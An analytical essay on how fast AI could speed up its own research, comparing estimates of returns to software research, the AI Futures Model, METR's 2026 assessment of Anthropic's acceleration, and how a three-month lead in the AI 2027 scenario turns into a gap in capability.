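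The chess example doesn't show that the true figure is that high. A chess program is far better than any human player, and across a gap that wide, extra quantity may never make up for lower quality. But r depends on the value of the next small improvement, and between two models of similar ability, some finite number of extra copies would usually make up the difference. The Carlsen example is a better reason to doubt that the exchange rate stays fixed over many doublings than to choose a higher rate.

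Under Davidson and Houlden's own method, acceleration depends on counting new capabilities. They also calculated r with no credit for new capabilities and got 1 to 2, but that calculation leaves out the three downward adjustments in the table, which would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI point out that focusing on intelligence could raise or lower r. Smarter researchers may be worth much more than additional ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so treating it as the output of research would lower r.

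### Epoch AI's lower estimates

Ho and Whitfill made two kinds of estimate. The first used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were above 1, and highest for language models, but the uncertainty ranges included values below 1.

Their other method used data on OpenAI since late 2022. If software progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs:

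r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The annual growth rates, in natural logarithms, are 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. The weights of 0.67 and 0.33 are rough shares of research spending.

This r describes a company whose compute and staff both grow. In a takeoff on fixed hardware, only labor grows, and labor has a weight of one third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. The estimate from OpenAI's data falls to about 0.3.

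Davidson and Houlden adjusted for the same problem but reduced r by only a quarter. They reason that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown, so growing compute contributed less to past progress than it seems. But their model gives labor and compute equal weight, so a reduction of a quarter is right only if the useful supply of compute grew a third as fast as labor. If the two grew equally fast, the reduction should be half, and the final r would be 0.8 instead of 1.2. A reduction of two thirds would make it 0.5.

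The 0.3 estimate, however, leaves out new capabilities and improvements made after training. Adding Forethought's two upward adjustments would raise it to about 0.9, making the two groups' estimates much closer than their headline numbers. Neither group has data precise enough to show clearly whether r is above or below 1.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data on OpenAI's staff and spending omit computer vision and academic research, which have also contributed ideas to language models. Outside research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. They also doubt the underlying equation, which economists developed for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, not by orders of magnitude in a few years.

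### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model doesn't take r as an input. It simulates the parts of the research process separately, and the acceleration or slowdown follows from them. Each step of the simulation goes through the same loop:

1. AI does a growing share of coding tasks as effective compute rises, and people do the rest. One task is a poor substitute for another, so the tasks left to people hold back the total.
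2. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how much experimentation the company gets done. The model combines them with the formula from the debate over compute bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. On fixed chips, extra coding therefore helps less and less.
3. Multiplying the amount of experimentation by research taste gives research effort.
4. Research effort accumulates and raises software efficiency, but each further gain takes more effort.
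5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how good the next AI is at coding and at research taste.

The AI Futures Project divides the results into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder and the second with an SAR. The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third, AI does all the research and approaches the limits of intelligence. Some simulated takeoffs go from an SAR to ASI in months, but in others the acceleration dies out and reaching ASI requires more chips.

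By the third stage, extra coding adds little, and the result depends mostly on a contest between taste and difficulty.

### When taste alone is enough

The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If *S* is software efficiency,

growth rate of *S* = research effort / *S*^β.

With the median β of 0.315, each doubling of software efficiency means that the company needs 24% more effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The parameter *M* is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With the median *M* of 0.248, each doubling of effective compute improves taste by 19%.

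If the company adds no chips and gains nothing more from coding, research effort grows only through taste. Progress then accelerates only if *M* is greater than β. The AI Futures Project calls this acceleration a taste-only singularity. In the median case, each doubling of software efficiency raises difficulty by 24% and taste by 19%, so the next doubling takes about 5% longer. Doubling the research speedup multiplier takes about four doublings of software efficiency, so each doubling of the multiplier takes about 20% longer than the last.

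The ratio *M*/β is the number of times taste doubles when cumulative effort doubles, and its median value is 0.79. It plays the same role as r, so readers can compare the new model directly with the older estimates.

| Estimate | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's stated median | 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
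| Original forecast as a whole | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Davidson in 2022 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| Forethought in 2025 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| Threshold for acceleration | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| AI Futures Model, median | 0.79 | 1.2 | 26 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI data on fixed compute | 0.3 | 4.4 | Hundreds of thousands |

The table holds r constant, although most of these forecasters expect it to fall as software approaches its limits.

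A small change in *b* compounds into a large difference in time. In the original forecast, the multiplier takes about three months to double from 5 to 10. Ten doublings, including that one, take about 10 months if each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, but six and a half years if each takes 1.2 times as long. The first few doublings would be hard to tell apart, because the second takes about two months in the faster case and three and a half in the slower one, and companies can only estimate their multipliers.

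### Why the newer model is slower

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to how quickly AI's research taste improves. The old forecast derived this from Lifland's guess that people would need five years to get from a median researcher to an SAR. The new model bases it on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This is better evidence than a single guess, but it assumes that research taste will behave like those other skills. The project considers its estimate of β fairly aggressive, and a more cautious one would further slow the model's forecast takeoff.

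The simulations also vary widely around the median. *M* exceeds β in 38% of them, and 17% have a *b* below 0.7, so they accelerate at least as strongly as the old forecast. The 17% figure understates the agreement with the old forecast, because that forecast assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a *b* below the old forecast's. An early superhuman coder and a low *b* go together partly because the model assumes that an AI that learns to code quickly also tends to acquire taste quickly.

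A *b* of 1.2 also makes takeoff look slower than in the full model, where the company keeps buying chips and coding continues to improve a little. By coincidence, the chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median, about a year from the superhuman coder to ASI, is also 38%. Growing compute makes extremely slow takeoffs less likely, since a company whose software has stalled can still make progress with more hardware.

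The forecasters expect a faster takeoff than their model predicts. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 43% chance of going from an Automated Coder to ASI in under three years, and he raises this to 60%. His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This correction is reasonable, but it speeds up takeoff by adding hardware, so it doesn't support a high r.

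### Retraining and later changes

The original forecast assumed that every software improvement takes effect immediately. Better tools or prompts can work that quickly, but a better training algorithm helps only after the company has used it to train a new model. The forecast's last step, from an SIAR to ASI, takes about two months, which is too short for a three-month training run.

The company could cut a three-month training run to one week, but with the same chips, the run would use about a thirteenth of the compute. The company would then need a 13-fold gain in software efficiency to produce a model as good as before.

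In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed the model to simulate the training run of the leading AI, which lowered the chance of very fast takeoffs. Forethought had tested a simpler version of the idea a year earlier and found almost no effect. In that test, training time had to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled, and each halving required one doubling of software efficiency. Doubling the pace therefore took about six doublings of efficiency instead of five. The chance of making three years of progress in one year went from 56% to 57%.

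These results are compatible. Forethought's test assumes that a company can keep shortening its training runs as progress speeds up, and it measures progress over four months or a year. Retraining matters most if the whole takeoff lasts only a few months, and its effect then depends heavily on how short a useful training run can be.

Lifland's higher August estimates for research taste have the opposite effect, together raising *M* by about a sixth, to 0.29. If β stayed at 0.315, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last instead of 20%, and ten doublings would take 13 times as long as the first instead of 26. A revision well within the uncertainty therefore halves the time ten doublings would take.

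### Objections to the newer model

Thomas Kwa of METR objects that the model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to understand and easy to fit too closely to its authors' expectations. Changing one of them, which sets whether each doubling in the length of coding tasks AI can complete is easier than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters, but it can't replace the model for forecasting takeoff because it leaves out research taste. It shows that progress can be very fast even if research taste doesn't improve faster than research gets harder, since growing compute and coding automation can produce large gains over several years.

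Kwa also uses a β between 0.3 and 1, so the AI Futures Project's 0.315 is near the bottom of his range. The values aren't strictly comparable, because the models measure research effort differently. But if β were 0.65, the middle of that range, and *M* stayed at 0.248, each doubling of the multiplier would take about three times as long as the last. Taste would then contribute little after the first few doublings.

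The treatment of taste above the human range is just as uncertain. The model keeps the original forecast's lognormal assumption about skill until limits set in. Under that assumption, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable, but nobody has observed a researcher anywhere near that level. Taste may also become outdated, because researchers develop it by seeing how experiments turn out, and what they learned from one generation of AI models may be a poor guide to the next. A company short of chips would have fewer results to learn from just when its AI models were changing fastest. This effect would lower *M* as progress sped up, but the forecasting model doesn't include it.

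Kokotajlo himself trusts the model less for takeoff than for the arrival of automated coding, and wants to examine whether the time experiments take to run could be a tighter limit than the supply of chips. In December 2025 he thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any parameter, and he expected little new evidence within a year. Measurements of AI's research taste arrived in less than a year and give some direct information about *M*. No comparable measurement of β exists yet for a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing, because no leading company has been in that position.

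## Comparing the multipliers with measured speedups

Kokotajlo and Lifland had almost no measurements to use in April 2025. In November 2026, METR published an estimate based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. That implies a research speedup multiplier of roughly 2 to 3, from AI that is not yet a superhuman coder.

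The estimate makes the forecast's 5x multiplier more plausible. It is only weak evidence for the 25x multiplier and is barely relevant to the 250x one.

### Coding uplift, research speed and overall progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Even a true eightfold gain in coding productivity would not make a company's AI improve eight times as fast. The table estimates how much such a gain would speed up overall progress, using middling assumptions from the debates about coding, compute and software.

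| Quantity | Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | – | – | 8 |
| Researchers' output | Coding is 35% of their work | 8^0.35 | 2.1 |
| Research speedup multiplier | Labor and experiment compute matter equally | 2.1^0.5 | 1.4 |
| Overall pace of progress | Software is half of normal progress | 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 | 1.2 |

All four numbers describe the same company at the same moment, and any of them could appear in a headline as the speedup from AI. METR's Thomas Kwa worked through the second step for Anthropic. He assumed that new code is as good as old code, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under every formula he tried.

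The forecast's multipliers of 5, 25 and 250 belong in the third row, while most of the available measurements belong in the other rows. Converting an estimate of overall pace into one for coding or labor magnifies its errors.

### Developer trials and staff surveys

METR's best-known measurement, now mainly of historical interest, is a randomized trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

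A follow-up with newer tools found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues noted in August 2026 that METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Participants had to do some of their work without AI, which discourages the developers who gain most from it. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as the speedup grows. The participants also were not researchers at a leading AI company with access to unreleased models.

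Anthropic's staff surveys cover the right people but rely on their own impressions. According to the same August update, employees' reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. The gain (the uplift minus 1) therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months, because the April survey followed an unusually large jump in ability with the Mythos Preview model. In August, Kokotajlo himself estimated the coding uplift at 2, half of what staff had reported in April.

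Outside researchers doubted the surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish basic details such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) criticized the small sample, framing and coarse answer options of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. According to a thread that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, an earlier survey of heavy users had a median of 2 and a mean above 3, so a few very high answers pulled up the average.

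An honest report of a large speedup can also be misleading. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). If AI now does the setup in an hour, that task is perhaps ten times faster. But the experiment wasn't worth a day of anyone's time before, so the company has gained much less than a day of useful work.

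Kokotajlo argues that the trend in these surveys is informative even if the size of the reported gains isn't. If staff have always exaggerated the gain by the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected. But the exaggeration may well have grown as the company came to rely on AI and to talk publicly about how much it helped.

In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their own work. By October, the average answer had reached 12. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

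### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on its assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They did not test Anthropic's unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

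Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

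When METR included models from all developers, the increase fell to 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The unreleased models matter to the result. With public models alone, the index can look like a steady trend with one jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

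METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic employees disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to measure exactly how much AI was helping.

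The company's own figures were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of the report was just below 2, and the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. A doubling of progress due to AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold with its mid-July models.

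### From a doubling to a multiplier of 2 to 3

In November, Lifland and colleagues put the part of the speedup due to AI at 1.7. The two obvious ways to apply METR's 80% both give about that number. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8 = 1.74, and taking 80% of the extra growth in the index gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

The 1.7 figure is for overall progress, so it cannot yet be compared with the forecast's multipliers. The next table splits the acceleration logarithmically and then converts it using the formula for overall speedup, for two values of software's share of normal progress.

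| Overall pace | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Pace due to AI | Multiplier if software is 50% of progress | Multiplier if software is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

METR's central estimates give a multiplier of 2.1 to 2.5. The range that would not have surprised its staff gives multipliers from 1.3 to 3.8.

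These figures are higher because research gets harder over time, and the table compares today's pace with an earlier period's, when the problems were easier. A company that has made two years of progress in one year has used up more of the easy improvements than its staff and chips would normally have allowed.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes a rough allowance for this. She reasons that if overall progress has doubled because of software, software must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times because AI's share is uncertain. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor productivity must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the figure to about 10 because ideas have become harder to find. The research speedup multiplier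 in the forecast's sense would then be the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

Cotra's labor uplift of 10 means that researchers work ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many of them. She compares it to every researcher having ten days to work for each day that passes in the outside world.

She also points out that the 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But the 10 depends heavily on the weight given to compute, which weakens the support this match provides. With a compute weight of two thirds instead of a half, a software speedup of 2 to 3 would require labor to be 8 to 27 times as productive, before the adjustment for difficulty.

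### Other explanations for the acceleration

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has the most specific objection to crediting AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread started in 2024, the blogger points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled, in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. AI agents were still too weak for anyone to credit them with the change. Anthropic's pace didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

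This would explain why the increase is smaller when all developers are included, and why METR thought causes other than AI were important in late 2025. Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and it linked the acceleration to reasoning models. So a new training method can double the pace of progress for a long time without any help from AI researchers.

METR's evidence that the change was lasting doesn't resolve the objection, since OpenAI's change lasted too. Resolving it would require METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, which are redacted. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the multiplier would be between 1.6 and 1.8. If AI caused none of it, the report would be no evidence for a multiplier above 1, although the code and survey data would still suggest some speedup.

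The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the gap between Mythos Preview and the model two months before it at more than eight months of ordinary progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. If so, the lasting acceleration would be smaller than 1.9. With 80% of it due to AI, the multiplier would be 1.7 to 2.

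It is also somewhat unclear what the index measures. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear account of how it differs from Epoch AI's, but guessed that it includes more coding and agent tasks. Those tasks use the skills most useful for research, so improvement in them is relevant. But the tasks also have clear answers, unlike much of the work at an AI company.

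Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks implies that the best AI of September 2026 should be able to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's own estimate for its internal research work was 1/133 of that, or about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

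Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how much research AI can do alone. It is weaker evidence against METR's speedup, because AI can save researchers a lot of time by doing many short tasks, and because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic. METR has found that research skills become harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

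### Ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind on others

Lifland and colleagues calculated that Anthropic's 1.7x speedup from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Anthropic had reached that speedup in November 2026, whereas the fictional company OpenBrain reaches it around April 2027.

The size of this lead depends on how one converts the scenario's multipliers into an overall pace. OpenBrain's multiplier is 4 in March 2027. If software accounts for half of normal progress, the overall pace that month is 2.5, so the scenario's pace would pass 1.7 earlier and the lead would be shorter than five months. Allowing for the growing difficulty of research would lower the scenario's pace and lengthen the lead again.

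Nine months earlier, the scenario's prediction for the same measure had been one of its least accurate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

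The research speedup was behind the scenario mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

The 65% also depends on giving each category of prediction the same weight. It rises to 75% if every prediction is weighted equally. By July 2026, newer data had raised the preferred figure to about 75%, and in August the forecasters gave a range of 70% to 90%. Over the 16 months since publication, that range would leave reality two to five months behind the scenario.

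Progress can be behind the forecast on average but ahead on the research speedup because the two comparisons cover different things. The grading measures how far AI, revenue, chip supplies and much else had come since April 2025. METR's figure describes how fast one company's models were improving in late 2026. A company that starts slowly and then speeds up will still be behind the forecast when it begins improving faster than forecast. If it keeps improving faster, it will eventually catch up on the other measures that depend on AI's abilities, but not necessarily on those that depend on building data centers.

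### How the forecasts changed

The forecasters had already been moving their dates earlier, though not steadily. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

One of their methods in August was to extrapolate coding uplift. Kokotajlo assumed that the uplift was 2, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) would double every five months, and that the uplift would be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he also gave weight to other evidence.

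METR's report came less than three months later and surprised them. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

On November 10, the forecasters published new estimates for a superhuman AI researcher, using their newer and less demanding definition.

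| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in research speedup per point on the capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

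All of them now expected the milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the most aggressive, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Most of the methods use data about Anthropic from the same period, so they are not independent. If the company's acceleration has another cause or its staff exaggerate, several of the dates would move later.

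The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the small minority of runs that match an outcome that was very unlikely under the model. Such a large miss may mean that the model's structure is wrong, not just its parameters, in which case the matching runs are a poor guide to what happens next. METR's rough estimate may also be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to have a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

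Cotra argues, more boldly, that if AI already lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, better AI will soon increase the speedup further, and each improvement will make the next one come sooner. Extended naively, this leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion requires the acceleration to compound, so AI must improve at research faster than research gets harder. A single year of faster progress can't establish that, particularly if a new training method caused part of the increase.

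Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the steps in this feedback loop. He made his largest update on the first step, from more capable AI to more research labor, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress had produced far more extra labor than he expected. He updated only slightly on whether extra labor can speed up research when compute is short, and a little more on how much progress a given research effort produces. He now thinks accelerating progress is more likely than before, but writes that "it could still go either way."

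### What a multiplier near 2.5 implies for 5, 25 and 250

The multiplier of 5 looks more plausible now than it did on the forecast's own evidence. The factors listed to support it seemed to overlap, so 3 or 4 was at least as easy to defend, and a harsh correction gave 2.6. But if AI that people still have to direct and check has already raised the multiplier to between 2 and 3, then 2.6 is probably too low for agents that match the best coder and are 30 times as fast and numerous.

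However, the best models today are good at designing experiments as well as coding, and a superhuman coder needn't be. Some of the 2x to 3x speedup may come from that ability, so it isn't a lower limit on what coding alone can contribute.

METR's result also does little to show how much compute limits research. If AI has made research labor ten times as productive, as Cotra estimates, the multiplier would be 2.4 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 and 3.2 with an elasticity of 1. Both multipliers fit the evidence, although of the two elasticities, only 1 would allow a multiplier of 25. They give very different multipliers only with far more research labor than any company has had so far.

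This evidence conflicts with only the most pessimistic views, because AI could not have had much effect if labor were useless without more experiments. Davidson likewise thinks the report counts against an extreme bottleneck but does not test the view that compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of specific ones.

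The evidence is even less direct for the multiplier of 250, which requires research taste about ten times better than the best human's. A speedup from AI that mostly helps people carry out their own ideas can't show whether such taste is possible.

The rate of change is more informative than the level, but nobody has measured it well. If the speedup in overall progress due to AI rose from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, the gain doubled about every three months. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of a multiplier of 5 around April 2027, a month after the scenario's date for the superhuman coder. If the May figure was 1.4, the same calculation gives October 2027. The 1.2 is only an assumption that the forecasters tried, so the six-month difference depends on a number that no one outside Anthropic can check.

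More measurements of the multiplier could begin to show which view is right. If AI takes over most of the remaining coding and the multiplier stays below 3, compute or human judgment is probably limiting the speedup, and the forecast's multiplier of 25 will look much too high. If the multiplier passes 5 while people still do an important part of the coding, the forecast's first multiplier was too low.

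## Working out what a head start becomes

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders are two months ahead of DeepCent when they decide whether to pause. At a steady research speedup multiplier of 25, two months of work equal about four years of human research. A lead can therefore be measured in months or in the amount of research that the leader has done and the follower hasn't.

If both companies have the same compute, the multipliers change only the gap in ability. With the original forecast's numbers, a three-month lead becomes an enormous gap by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. With the median estimates from the same forecasters' newer model, the gap shrinks if hardware stays fixed. Theft, an early release or a long pause can remove most or all of the lead whatever the multipliers are.

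### How far ahead OpenBrain is

The scenario gives OpenBrain's lead at several points.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | Position of its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | – | Other companies 3 to 9 months behind |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | DeepCent about 6 months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | – |
| March 2027 | 4 | – |
| June 2027 | 10 | – |
| July 2027 | – | US rivals release models close to OpenBrain's from January |
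| August 2027 | 25 | DeepCent 2 months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | DeepCent 2 months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | – | DeepCent 3 months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | – | DeepCent about level |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | 200 | DeepCent slightly behind, with a multiplier of 150 |

The US rivals are about six months behind in July, judging by what they have released, though their internal models may be better.

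DeepCent catches up mainly by spying. In early 2026, stealing OpenBrain's best model, Agent-1, would have sped up DeepCent's research by almost 50%. China waits until February 2027 and steals Agent-2, which has tripled OpenBrain's pace. The theft takes less than two hours, but DeepCent then needs time to get the model running efficiently. Its spies also pass on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. OpenBrain catches the last of the spies in August, so DeepCent has to train its own models. *AI 2027* predicts that DeepCent will then fall further behind because it has less compute.

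### A leader and a follower with equal compute

A simple model, which is not in the scenario or the takeoff forecast, isolates the effect of the multipliers. Two companies have the same staff and compute and make the same discoveries in the same order, but one starts three months later. Neither learns from the other.

The follower then reaches every milestone exactly three months after the leader. Faster research doesn't lengthen the lag, because the follower speeds up in the same way when it gets to the same point. What grows is the amount of research separating them:

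gap in human-only years = multiplier × lag in years.

A three-month lead is worth 1.25 human-only years at a multiplier of 5, 6.25 at 25 and 62.5 at 250.

These figures assume the multiplier has been steady for three months, which it hasn't in a fast takeoff. Three months before the leader's multiplier reaches 250, it is only 29. The lag should be multiplied by the leader's average multiplier over the past three months. The last two columns of the table allow for this by using the path from the takeoff forecast, where the multiplier rises exponentially with human-only years of progress.

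| Leader reaches | Leader's multiplier | Gap at a steady multiplier | Follower's multiplier on the forecast's path | Gap on the forecast's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | 6.25 years | 7 | 3.1 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | 62.5 years | 29 | 18 years |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | 500 years | 67 | 106 years |

The 500-year figure can't be right, since the whole takeoff contains only 118 human-only years. But the smaller gaps are still large. The follower has barely passed the SAR milestone when the leader has an SIAR, and is less than halfway from an SAR to an SIAR when the leader has ASI.

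The same path converts a difference in multipliers back into time. Going from 10 to 25 takes 1.8 months, which is close to DeepCent's two-month lag in August 2027. Going from 150 to 200 takes about five days, so OpenBrain's lead in February 2028, in the slowdown ending, is much shorter than the two months it had in October.

### How much the gap depends on the multipliers

The next table repeats the calculation for a three-month lead with lower multipliers, keeping the human-only years between milestones the same.

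| Multipliers | Gap when the leader reaches SAR | SIAR | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 | 3.1 years | 18 years | 106 years |
| Moderately lower: 3, 18, 180 and 1,440 | 2.5 years | 15 years | 99 years |
| All four halved | 2.0 years | 13 years | 85 years |
| All four low: 2.6, 10, 40 and 140 | 1.8 years | 7.5 years | 29 years |

Halving the multipliers reduces the gap by only a fifth to a third. In a slower takeoff, the leader's multiplier three months ago was closer to what it is now, which partly makes up for the lower values. Lower multipliers mainly delay the leader, which reaches an SIAR about 8 months after the superhuman coder with the original multipliers, 17 months after with the halved ones, and 22 months after with the lowest set.

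The advantage changes more if the multiplier stops rising. If it stays at 25 after the SAR milestone, the gap grows to 6.25 human-only years within three months and stays there for the rest of the takeoff, which lasts about five years. By the end, the gap is about 5% of the takeoff's 118 human-only years.

### Whether the gap in ability grows or shrinks

A rising multiplier always widens the gap between the two companies, measured in years of human-only research. That measure can be misleading, because each improvement takes more research than the last. The ratio between the companies' multipliers is a better measure of who has the better AI. That ratio grows only if each doubling of the multiplier takes less time than the one before.

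Suppose the leader's multiplier has just doubled from 5 to 10 in three months. The follower is three months behind, so its multiplier is 5 and the leader's is twice as high. The table shows the ratio of the leader's multiplier to the follower's after more doublings.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Source of the estimate | Ratio after 5 doublings | Ratio after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
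| 0.7 | Original takeoff forecast | 7 | 120 |
| 0.89 | Forethought's model | 2.9 | 6 |
| 1 | Threshold for acceleration | 2 | 2 |
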